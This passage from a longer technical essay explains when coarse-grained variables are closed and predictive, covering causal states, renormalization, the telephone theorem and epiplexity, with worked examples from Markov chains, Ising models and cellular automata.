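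Two learners that observe the same source with different values of β can therefore differ on what counts as structure and what counts as noise without either being wrong. Their coarse models will often be similar, because learners discard the largest differences between futures last.

### When a summary predicts itself

In these examples the learner predicts the same symbols it observes. Someone who uses a thermometer wants to forecast temperatures from earlier temperatures and ignore the molecules. They can do this without losing predictive accuracy only if the temperature has *closure*, meaning its past predicts its future as well as the full detail does.

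A system with three states shows what closure requires. From state a, the system moves to b1 or b2 with equal probability. From b1, it returns to a with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays put, and b2 behaves in the same way. An observer who can't tell b1 from b2 sees only a and b. After a comes b, and after b comes a or b with equal probability. Knowing which b the system is in would not improve the forecast, so the two states merge exactly. (The merged system is the source with no double 0s, with a in place of 0.)

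Now suppose that b2 returns to a with probability 0.2 instead. The longer the system stays in b, the more likely it is to be in b2, so the chance of a return falls with time:

| Steps spent in b so far | Chance that a comes next, when b2 returns with probability 0.5 | The same chance, when b2 returns with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.284 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.204 |

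An observer who remembers only the current label now faces 0.671 bits of uncertainty per step. Remembering the whole history of labels reduces this to 0.663, and seeing the full detail reduces it to 0.623. The merger has failed because even the whole history of labels leaves 0.04 bits more uncertainty than the full detail does. The merger also makes the system look more complicated, since the full system has three causal states but the merged one has infinitely many, one for a and one for each number of steps spent in b.

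Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give the exact condition for a three-state system. Two states can merge if they have the same probability of moving to the third. How the system moves between the merged states makes no difference. They also define three kinds of closure for a summary Z of a detailed process X:

- *Informational closure.* The past of Z gives as much information about the future of Z as the past of X does, however far ahead one looks: I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).
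- *Causal closure.* One machine groups the detailed pasts that give the same forecast of Z, and another groups the pasts of Z that do so. Z is causally closed if the states of the two machines match one to one. Every difference that matters to the future of Z is then visible in Z itself.
- *Computational closure.* Each state of Z's epsilon-machine is a group of states from X's epsilon-machine. One can then get the theory of Z by simplifying the theory of X, without starting again from data.

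For stationary processes with discrete states, Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. The result is useful because informational closure concerns only prediction, while causal closure is meant to describe the effects of interventions. To control a causally closed variable, one can set it and ignore how the detail realises it. The guarantee holds only if X includes everything relevant. If X leaves out a hidden cause, the machines capture only the best available predictions.

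Both properties imply computational closure if Z depends only on the current state of X. A summary that consists of the previous state of X can be informationally closed without being computationally closed.

The converse fails even for summaries of the current state. Rosas and colleagues give a chain with four states in which 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 produces a sequence with the same statistics as fair coin tosses. A coin's epsilon-machine has a single state, which is trivially a grouping of the lower-level states, so the summary is computationally closed. But the full state determines the next merged symbol. A learner with access only to the summary would treat that symbol as random and could not discover the error from its own data.

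That example also depends on the starting probabilities, and changing them can break the pattern. Rosas and colleagues trace this to an older distinction in the theory of Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A chain is strongly lumpable if merging its states into given groups yields a Markov chain from every starting distribution, and weakly lumpable if this holds for at least one. Computational closure corresponds to weak lumpability of the epsilon-machine. Informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability, if the machine can get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. Informational closure is therefore more robust, because it depends on the transition probabilities and hardly at all on how often the system visits each state.

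Some familiar physical quantities pass this test exactly. In the Ehrenfest model of diffusion, a container has two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other side with a fixed probability. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the chosen one is on the left with probability 3/4, no matter which 30 they are. The number on the left is therefore a closed variable. Its entropy is about 3.7 bits at equilibrium, whereas recording which side each molecule is on takes 40 bits. But most coarse-grainings of most Markov chains are not closed. Real systems are at best approximately closed, as when merging states loses 0.04 bits of predictive information per step. Whether to merge then depends on how much weight the learner gives to saving memory relative to predicting accurately.

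### What makes a macrostate

Physicists describe the same gas at several levels. Thermodynamics uses totals for the whole container, hydrodynamics uses densities that vary from place to place, and both work. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore (2003) argue that such descriptions depend on both the observer and the physics. The observer chooses what to measure and predict, and the physics then determines which variables the prediction needs.

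Shalizi and Moore's procedure starts from the chosen measurements and checks whether earlier readings would improve predictions made from the current ones. If they would, it adds variables. The position of a particle moving at constant velocity is not enough to predict its motion, but two successive positions give its velocity, and position and velocity together are enough. Similarly, the response of an iron magnet depends on the history of the fields applied to it until its present magnetisation is added to the variables. The procedure also removes distinctions that don't affect the predictions. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same either way up, so labelling one end the head and the other the tail would make no difference. The process stops at the causal states of the original measurements, which are the coarsest set of states that predicts those measurements as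 well as possible. Shalizi and Moore propose that good macrostates are these causal states.

Shalizi and Moore say that one level of description *emerges* from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and a larger fraction of its information helps predict its own future. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure. Recording its fluctuating internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 are still useful for prediction a millisecond later, an efficiency of 0.87. Recording the complete molecular state takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, of which about half are still useful after a nanosecond, but almost none would be after a millisecond.

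Like the shortest description of a complete history, the causal states of the full molecular state don't involve energy or pressure, because the full molecular state is already its own best predictor. Macroscopic variables appear when the learner has to predict macroscopic measurements, but even then the summary depends on how often those measurements are taken. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, with the temperature and number of molecules held fixed, one reading doesn't help predict the next, so the smallest optimal summary has a single state.

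*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2015) presents a framework called state-space compression, in which the user specifies what to predict, a penalty for prediction errors and a penalty for the computation required. To predict where the centre of a flock of 1,000 birds will be, one could track the position and velocity of every bird, which takes 6,000 numbers. Depending on how the birds respond to one another, 15 numbers describing the flock's centre, its total momentum and an ellipsoid fitted to its shape might work nearly as well. The best summary for predicting something else might not involve the flock's shape at all.

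In *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014) responded to an earlier version of Wolpert and colleagues' framework. They objected that it had no method for finding the best summary and that its examples were ad hoc. They added that the causal states already solve the problem when accuracy matters far more than the amount of computation. Even if so, the framework still adds something, because statistical complexity measures the bits a summary holds in memory, not the computation needed to run it forward. A summary with more variables can take less computation to run if each variable affects only a few others. This could determine which variables a learner uses when its computation is fixed.

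### Many closed summaries of one system

Closure rules out most coarse-grainings, but it rarely leaves just one. The full detail is always closed, and so is a constant, which carries no information. Any part of the system that is pure noise is also closed, since nothing predicts it. Rosas and colleagues remove such cases by comparing epsilon-machines instead of summaries. Noise then counts as equivalent to the constant, and two exact copies of one variable count as a single level. The remaining levels form a hierarchy, each with its own rules, much like software on a computer.

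Even this smaller hierarchy contains variables that hardly anyone would think of. In the cellular automaton rule 150, a cell's next state is 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. On a ring, each cell affects the next state of three cells, including itself, so the parity of the total number of 1s (whether it is odd or even) never changes. This parity is closed and carries one bit, but reading it requires looking at every cell, and misreading a single cell gives the wrong answer. If each cell of a 1,000-cell ring also flipped with a probability of 1% at every step, parity would still be closed, but its next value would be practically a fair coin toss, so almost nothing about it could be predicted.

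*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) traces whole families of closed variables to symmetries. A symmetry of a Markov process is a rearrangement of its states that leaves every transition probability unchanged. Merging all the states that symmetries turn into one another always gives a closed variable. In the three-state example, swapping b1 and b2 is a symmetry when both return to a with probability 0.5, but not when one of them returns with probability 0.2. A merger can also be exact without a symmetry. If both returned with probability 0.5 but a led to b1 nine times in ten, the swap would not be a symmetry, yet merging b1 and b2 would still give a closed variable. A system with many symmetries has a closed variable for the full set of symmetries and for every subset that itself forms a group.

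Rosas tested this on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which a disturbed pattern of activity settles towards a stored one. Networks of 20 by 20 neurons stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. One closed variable records how closely the current activity matches each letter, regardless of orientation. Another also records whether the letter is mirrored, and others record different combinations of rotation and reflection. Rosas used each variable's current value to predict its value 250 steps later, and the variables derived from symmetries gave much better predictions than random coarse-grainings of the same size.

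A person reading the network's output would probably care about the letter, while someone checking for printing errors might care only about the mirroring. The dynamics support both. *Emergence*, a 2025 review that ranges from physics to sociology, questions how closure relates to novelty, another common way to define emergence. A variable can be self-contained without being new or interesting to anyone.

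Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions." The causal states are the same for any two learners with the same measurements to predict, but closure doesn't determine which measurements those are or which level of description humans use. People presumably arrived at theirs through their senses, their needs and what they can move with their hands. But those influences alone would lead one to expect good variables to differ from one system to the next, and some don't. Temperature is useful for almost everything, including materials whose microscopic physics has little in common. Shalizi and Moore wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody could say why.

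## Which variables still matter at larger scales?

Renormalization, a method from statistical physics, partly explains why temperature is useful for materials that have little else in common. Physicists repeatedly replace a description of a system with a coarser one and track how its parameters change. Most of the parameters shrink towards zero as the scale grows, so materials that differ only in those parameters behave alike at large scales.

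### Group, summarise, rescale, repeat

The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and heat weakens this tendency. One step of renormalization, in a version devised by Leo Kadanoff, goes as follows:

1. Group the spins into 2-by-2 blocks.
2. Replace each block with one spin that points the way most of its members do.
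3. Shrink the picture so that the blocks are as far apart as the original spins were.
4. Find the interactions between block spins that produce the same large-scale statistics.

The next step does the same to the block spins. A parameter is **relevant** if it grows with each step and **irrelevant** if it shrinks.

Mehta and Schwab (2014) describe an exact calculation for a single row of spins in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*. Each step drops every second spin. If J is the strength of the interaction, neighbours have a correlation of tanh J. Correlations multiply along the row, so spins two places apart have a correlation of tanh² J. These spins become neighbours after the step, so the new strength J′ satisfies tanh J′ = tanh² J. A correlation of 0.9 between neighbours falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19 in four steps, and at large scales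 the row looks like a series of independent coin tosses.

On a two-dimensional grid, the blocks look more disordered after each step if the magnet is above a critical temperature, as if it were getting hotter, and more ordered if it is below. The distance from the critical temperature is therefore relevant. A weak extra interaction between spins two places apart changes the critical temperature slightly, but its other effects fade at larger scales. As a result, systems with different microscopic details can look similar at those scales, which physicists call universality.

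### The simplest case is averaging

One example starts with independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, which could describe the waiting times between radioactive decays. Each step adds ten numbers and divides the total by √10, which keeps the variance at 1. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve's. Both are zero for a bell curve.

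| Draws in each block | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

All four columns follow one formula. A series of numbers called cumulants describes the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. When the variance is 1, the third and fourth are the skewness and excess kurtosis. Cumulants of independent draws add up, so summing b draws multiplies the k-th cumulant by b. Dividing the sum by √b divides that cumulant by b^(k/2). The net factor is b^(1−k/2), which is above 1 for the mean, equal to 1 for the variance and below 1 for all higher cumulants. By 100 draws, little besides the mean and variance is left. Dice and coins end up with the same bell curve, as the central limit theorem states.

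Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) give a similar formula for random images in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* In their model, the probability of an image depends on its squared brightness, squared gradient, squared second derivative and so on, with weights y₀, y₁, y₂, …. Averaging over blocks of b by b pixels, with a suitable rescaling, multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With b = 10, y₀ grows a hundredfold, y₁ stays the same, y₂ shrinks to a hundredth and y₃ to a ten-thousandth. The first two weights are therefore enough to tell two such types of image apart by their large-scale features.

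### Coarse rules for cellular automata

These examples concern statistics that don't change with time. In a cellular automaton, a coarse variable also has to follow a rule of its own, and for some automata it seems impossible to find one that does. Stephen Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to run all million steps or do equivalent work. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) tests whether the coarse variables of such systems can still be predicted.

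They took the 256 simplest rules, grouped the cells into blocks of N, and looked for a map from the 2^N possible block patterns to a smaller set of coarse states. A map succeeds if running the original rule for N steps and then applying the map always gives the same result as applying the map first and then running some coarse rule for one step. The coarse row then has closure from every starting point. With two coarse states, there are 14 non-constant maps to try for blocks of two cells, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four.

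Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow checked all two-state maps for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new pairs in which one rule coarse-grains to another, but no coarse-graining of those 16 rules, and left open whether any exists.

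Some of the successful variables are ones a person might choose. In Rule 184, a model of traffic, a car moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a three-state coarse rule that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. If a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the coarse row follows rule 128, which steadily shrinks runs of 1s from both ends. Changing a cell outside these runs can alter more and more of the detailed pattern without affecting the coarse row, much as nudging one molecule leaves a gas's temperature unchanged.

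The coarse row gives little information about rule 146, however. A coarse cell is 1 after two coarse steps (six steps of the original rule) only if it and the two coarse cells on each side all started as 1. In a random row, each of the five starts as 1 with probability 1/8, so only one coarse cell in 32,768 is still 1 after those two steps. From then on, the forecast is almost always 0, while the original cells still look random.

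The result for rule 110 is even less informative. This rule can carry out any computation, so it is irreducible. But it never produces the pattern 01010, so a variable that marks this pattern is always 0 after the first step. That forecast is correct but useless, and it has nothing to do with the rule's gliders. Israeli and Goldenfeld give a better example in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They describe a 14-state automaton that can also carry out any computation. For one way of completing its rule table, it has a coarse version that records three types of lasting structure and ignores the rest. A system with irreducible details can therefore have predictable high-level variables, but predictability alone does not make a variable useful.

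The number of successes is surprising because a map has to satisfy far more conditions than it has adjustable parts. With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules had a two-state coarse-graining, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to the rules' simplicity. The rule table for blocks of seven cells has 2,097,152 entries, but a short program can generate it from the 8 bits of the original rule. In their experiments, automata with more compressible tables were more likely to have coarse-grainings. They conjecture, but have not proved, that almost every automaton has one at a large enough scale. Simplicity seems to make high-level variables more common, even though a simple law left an ideal learner with no need for them in the ring of 1,000 cells.

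### What a block reveals about its surroundings

Trying every map works only for tiny blocks, so physicists usually choose one by intuition, which can fail. In an antiferromagnet, for example, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. A perfectly ordered 2-by-2 block has two spins up and two down, so a majority vote ties and misses the order.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, use a criterion instead of intuition to choose how to summarise a block of spins. Among summaries H of a given size, the best has the most mutual information I(H;E) with the distant surroundings E. They leave the spins in a buffer zone around the block out of E to exclude short-range correlations. For an antiferromagnet, this criterion would favour a sum that flips the sign of every other spin.

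A neural network was trained to find summaries that still matter at larger scales, using only samples. For 2-by-2 blocks of the Ising model, it gave all four spins equal weight, which is Kadanoff's block spin. Repeating the procedure on a grid of 128 by 128 spins located the critical temperature to within 1%.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's second test was the dimer model, in which dominoes cover a grid completely. The right large-scale variables are quantities that behave like the horizontal and vertical parts of an electric field, rather than the dominoes themselves. Physicists had derived this with some difficult mathematics, and the network found the same variables. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that agreed strongly with each other and with nothing else. The network ignored these pairs, despite their obvious pattern, because they carried no information about distant parts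 of the grid.

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) explain why this works in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*. They choose the summary H of a block V that minimises

I(V;H) − β · I(H;E)

This is Still and Crutchfield's trade-off between memory and foresight, with the block replacing the past and its surroundings replacing the future. The summary is again empty at low β and gains features of the block one at a time as β rises. Gordon and colleagues prove that the first feature is the most relevant variable in the sense of renormalization, for systems with short-range interactions and a thick buffer. For the Ising model at its critical temperature, this feature is the magnetisation.

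The buffer separates the features because their correlations with the surroundings fade at different rates. Suppose each layer of the buffer cuts one feature's correlation to a half and another's to a quarter. After ten layers, the first is about 1/1,000 of its original value and the second about 1/1,000,000, so a summary with limited room will keep the first.

This lets learners settle on a discrete list of variables, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, but only when the rates differ. In the dimer model, the horizontal and vertical fields matter equally, and a network with two outputs learned the vertical field and the sum of both fields. That pair contains the same information as the two fields, but a physicist would probably not have chosen it. The gear example has the same problem, since a learner might track a mixture of speed and temperature.

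### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's telephone theorem also concerns what survives at a distance, but it isn't specific to magnets or any other system. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on form a Markov chain, each depending directly only on the one before. For example, M₁ could be the state of an engine and the others successive shells of air around it. The theorem states that, as n grows, the difference between P(M₁|Mₙ) and P(M₁|Mₙ₊₁) goes to zero with probability 1. Far from the engine, neighbouring shells therefore give almost the same information about it.

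The proof starts from the fact that a shell cannot contain more information about the engine than the shell inside it does. I(M₁;Mₙ) therefore never rises with n. It can't fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite, the losses must shrink towards zero. The loss from one shell to the next equals I(M₁;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁), which is what the inner shell would add for someone who already knew the outer one. Once this is tiny, knowing both shells is hardly better than knowing the outer one. Knowing both is also no better than knowing the inner one, since the outer shell gets all its information about the engine from it. So the two shells must give nearly the same forecast. (The full proof uses a convergence theorem for random sequences to get the result with probability 1.)

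For example, suppose that players in a game of telephone pass on two random bits, always repeating the second correctly but flipping the first 10% of the time. The first bit initially carries one bit of information about its original value. This falls to 0.531 bits after one whisper, 0.320 after two, and 0.008 after ten. In the long run, only the second bit still carries information about the original message.

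The theorem does not prove that distant parts of a system interact through low-dimensional summaries, although Wentworth has sometimes cited it in support of that claim. If every player repeated a million-bit message perfectly, all million bits would survive. The theorem also does not guarantee that the surviving information has a form anyone would find simple or meaningful.

Information can also survive without being copied perfectly. Suppose the second player flips the bit one time in 8, the third one time in 18, and the k-th one time in 2k². No player is perfectly reliable, but at least 0.189 bits still get through, however long the line is. The forecasts based on successive players' reports keep getting closer together but never become equal.

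The theorem's most serious limit is that it describes infinite distances, where there may be no information left. In the row of spins, all information eventually disappears. People care about what survives over centimetres or kilometres, and the theorem does not give the rate at which information fades. Gordon and colleagues calculate rates, but for a narrower class of systems. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had little success calculating natural abstractions in the Game of Life, although a local version of the calculation worked well in an image-generating network.

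### Do neural networks renormalize?

Later layers of a deep network often respond to larger and more abstract features. Mehta and Schwab argued that this layered processing resembles renormalization. They studied restricted Boltzmann machines, networks in which a layer of hidden units models the statistics of a layer of visible ones. These machines can be stacked by training each one on the hidden units of the one before it.

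Kadanoff's renormalization method also links visible spins to hidden ones, through an adjustable function T. Mehta and Schwab showed that this method matches the network exactly if T = H − E, where H is the energy function that generates the data and E is the network's energy function. They then trained a network with four layers, of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on samples of a 40-by-40 Ising model close to its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer. The training penalised connections, which favours small groups of spins, but the network's design did not specify which spins were neighbours.

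The exact match doesn't show that training selects the variables that matter at large scales, because one can define T in this way for any energy function E, including that of a badly trained network. Koch-Janusz and Ringel found a case in which training doesn't select them. On the dimer model, a standard Boltzmann machine learned features unrelated to the electric fields. Its training rewards it for reproducing the data, and a strong local pattern helps with that even if it has no effect further away.

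Like the standard machine, a simplicity-seeking learner encodes any regularity, including the agreement between two isolated spins, because doing so saves bits. It may find the large-scale variables, but its objective gives them no priority unless it has to predict large-scale or distant things.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick objected more generally that renormalization is more like supervised learning, in which someone specifies what to predict, than like the search for patterns in unlabelled data. To predict whether Alice will burn her finger in a liquid, almost all one needs to know about its 10^23 or so particles is their temperature. An effective field theory keeps only the large-scale variables, and they write that without some such question "there is nothing natural about an effective field theory approximation".

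Recent work tries to use renormalization to interpret networks without assuming that networks perform it. In *Opportunity Space* (2025), Greenspan proposed coarse-graining both the process that generates the training data and the network's internal activity, treating each as a statistical system. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) sets out what any such scheme would have to establish, including what "scale" means inside a network, which features are small enough to ignore, and when different scales separate cleanly. Defining scale is hard because a network's units have no obvious distances between them, unlike a magnet's spins, which have positions in space.

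### How much does the observer choose?

To describe a system at a larger scale, someone has to decide which parts to group, how to summarise them and when to stop. If these choices were arbitrary, the remaining variables would depend as much on the observer as on the world.

Local physics largely determines the first choice. Things directly affect only what is close to them, which makes the laws much shorter to write. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick give the example of a microphone that records air pressure at successive moments. For 1,000 readings, a general model whose statistics involve only single readings and pairs has 501,501 parameters. If only successive readings interact, about 2,000 are enough, and if the law is also the same at all times, three are enough.

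Suppose someone shuffles the readings of every recording in the same way. Stating the original order takes about 8,500 bits, far fewer than half a million parameters would need, so with enough recordings the shortest description would restore the order. A simplicity-seeking learner can thus discover which things are neighbours. If it groups anything, grouping neighbours also limits how many other groups each one interacts with. In a row of cells, a block of ten adjacent cells borders only two other blocks, while a block of ten scattered cells may interact with twenty.

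Physics does less to determine how to summarise a block. The largest of 100 exponential draws has a skewness of about 1.15, compared with 0.2 for their sum, and taking the largest of more draws would not bring the skewness to zero. An engineer building flood defences has good reason to care about the largest value. Israeli and Goldenfeld often found several valid maps for the same automaton. They agree with Shalizi and Moore that the system determines which descriptions work and the observer chooses among them.

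Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion narrows the choice of variables because many observers share an interest in what affects distant things. A hand, a camera and a thermometer are all far larger than an atom, and each responds to a magnet or a gas mainly through variables that remain after averaging over many atoms. Learners with such sensors should therefore agree on temperature and pressure even if their goals differ.

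Trees are a harder case. At the scale of a continent, individual trees average out into forest cover, and at the scale of a cell they are too large to appear as objects. Trees are a useful abstraction only at scales in between, where many details have averaged out but many remain, and neither universality nor the telephone theorem determines which of the remaining details a learner should keep.

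## What changes when the learner's resources are limited?

A learner's data and computing power help determine which of the remaining details it keeps. An addition to its model is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than are needed to state it.

### How much data a detail needs

If a coin lands heads 52.6% of the time, a learner that treats it as fair uses one bit per toss. A learner that knows the bias saves about 0.002 bits per toss, but it has to state the bias, which is a parameter of its model. After n tosses, the best estimate of the bias is still uncertain by roughly 1/√n, so stating it more precisely would waste bits. Stating a number between 0 and 1 to that precision takes about log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits.

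| Tosses | Cost of the parameter (bits) | Saving on the tosses (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

With 1,000 tosses, the shortest description models the coin as fair and the 26 heads above the expected 500 as noise. This is reasonable because a fair coin lands at least that far from 500 heads about one time in ten. With a million tosses, the shortest description includes the bias.

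Suppose a learner needs 200 bits to define a species of tree, and the definition then saves five bits per sighting. After 40 sightings, the definition has saved as many bits as it took. Two learners with the same preference for short descriptions can therefore differ on which species are worth defining, because one has seen more forests.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for trained models when computing power is unlimited. As the dataset grows, the model in the best two-part code never gets shorter, and its average error never gets larger. The paper is mainly about what happens when computing power is limited too.

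### Structure and noise under a time limit

Milk stirred into coffee forms complex swirls before it mixes evenly. *The First Law of Complexodynamics* discusses why such complexity rises and then falls, while entropy only grows. Sophistication, the length of the model in an ideal two-part code, doesn't measure this complexity well. A program with unlimited time could reproduce the swirls from the laws of fluids and a suitable random starting state, so the swirls would add hardly anything to the model's length.

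Finzi and colleagues instead allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. Their data are a random variable X, such as a dataset drawn from some source. A permitted program P must be able both to calculate the probability of any possible dataset and to generate random ones within the limit. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. The length of P* is the **epiplexity** of X, written S_T(X). The second term, calculated for P*, is the **time-bounded entropy**, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this budget can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

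A sequence of fair coin flips has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program describes it as well as possible. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost none of either. Raising the time limit never increases the sum of the two, since every program permitted before is still permitted. But epiplexity alone can rise or fall.

The simpler approach of putting a time limit directly on sophistication fails because one short program can run any other program and stop it when time runs out. That program could serve as the "model" of every string, with all the real content in the data part, so every string would have about the same tiny sophistication.

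A time limit can make the best model longer. In mathematics, for example, a short program can generate every theorem by trying all possible strings and checking each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, uses this to argue that theorems have little structure for a learner with unlimited time. A learner with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores the patterns mathematicians often reuse.

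### Pseudorandom detail

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. It is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input) can tell its output from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. For a seed of k bits, an output of n bits and a distinguishing advantage of at most ε, Finzi and colleagues prove that

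n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c  and  S ≤ c + nε

where H and S are the time-bounded entropy and epiplexity for polynomial-time learners and c is a constant. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Shannon's entropy is only 256 bits, because the seed determines the rest. If ε is negligible, a polynomial-time learner needs about a million bits and finds almost no structure.

The proof uses a good model as a test for randomness. Coin tosses can rarely be compressed by much, so if a fast program often compressed the generator's output by ten bits, anyone could use the program's code lengths to distinguish that output from coin tosses, and the generator would not be secure.

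The theorem assumes that secure generators exist. Cryptographers build them from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions, but nobody has proved that any exist.

The seed also has to vary. If the data always came from the same seed, the best program could contain the seed's 256 bits. The formal definition limits a program's running time but not the time needed to find it, so it would allow this program even if no learner could discover the seed. A real learner has to find its model as well as run it, and Finzi and colleagues include training time in their practical estimates.

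In Bédard and Bergeron's simulated gas, an ideal learner could eventually discover the generator that placed the particles, but a learner with limited computing power would treat their starting positions as random. The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* applies similar reasoning to real gases, whose molecules follow deterministic laws. Observers with limited computing power perceive the molecules' motion as random, though other observers might not. The theorem about generators doesn't prove this about real gases, because nobody has shown that a gas is a secure generator.

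A learner can treat a system's exact state as random and still learn how its states are distributed. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state of the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, so far ahead that a small initial error would grow by a factor of about 10^13. Knowing the starting point made almost no difference to the model's accuracy, but its samples formed a good approximation of the butterfly-shaped distribution that the system settles into from any starting point.

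### Three cellular automata

No one can search all programs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. *Proof idea*, an early sketch, suggests why transformers might be a reasonable substitute. It conjectures that Bayesian learning over a transformer's parameters is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs that use a bounded amount of computation.

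Encoding a piece of data takes more bits when a network first sees it than it would after training. The sum of these extra bits over the whole of training estimates how much information the network has absorbed. If the excess averages half a bit per token over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. This is a better estimate than the number of bits in the trained network's weights, which would greatly overstate how much it has learned.

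A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to convey those samples to someone who already has the student. Its total is usually several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues applied the requential method to three of the 256 simplest cellular automaton rules. Each network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The test set contained 100 million tokens of final rows.

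| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The row shifts sideways | Low | Low |
| 30 | The row becomes a jumble | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Moving patterns form and collide | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, while their predictions on rule 54 kept improving slowly with more computing power.

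In all three cases, the first row completely determines the last one, so the randomness the networks found in rule 30 came entirely from their own limits. Rule 30 is also one of the 16 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining, so two quite different methods have failed to find usable high-level variables in it.

The total number of operations was not the networks' main limit, however, because an ordinary program could have predicted every row perfectly with far less computation. Running a rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates. If each token represents one cell, the test set contains about 1.6 million rows, and simulating them all takes about 5 billion updates. By the paper's formula, a network with just 3,000 parameters needs some 600 billion operations to process the test set.

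A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the largest networks in this experiment had nine, so they couldn't easily carry out 48 updates in sequence. Even if suitable weights exist, training has to find them. The results therefore show what trained transformers extract from each rule, not what the best program with the same budget would extract. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that using one architecture can distort their estimates, though they expect this to rarely change which datasets have more structure. They also note that the definition can be restricted to models that a given training method can reach.

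### When more compute removes structure

A hypothetical example shows how a limit on computation could make gliders worth describing. A learner must predict 1,000 final rows of 64 cells each and can choose among three models. The figures for the catalogue are invented.

| Model | Length (bits) | Operations per forecast | Bits still needed per forecast | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 20 | 64 | 64 | 64,020 |
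| Catalogue of gliders and collisions | 500 | 500 | 20 | 20,500 |
| The rule, run for 48 steps | 50 | 3,072 | 0 | 50 |

With fewer than 500 operations per forecast, the learner can use only coin tosses. With 500 to 3,071, the catalogue gives the shortest total, even though it is the longest model. With 3,072 or more, the learner can run the rule and no longer needs the catalogue. As the budget grows, the model's length rises from 20 bits to 500, then falls to 50.

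The amount of data also matters. For ten forecasts, a learner that couldn't run the rule would ignore the gliders, because the catalogue would take 700 bits in total and coin tosses would take only 660.

Finzi and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in real networks, again using rule 54 but this time for 64 steps. One type of network predicted the final row directly. Another also had to produce intermediate rows, which counted towards its computing budget and its description length. Producing two, four or eight rows in all gave no advantage over direct prediction, but there was an advantage to producing 16, one for every four steps.

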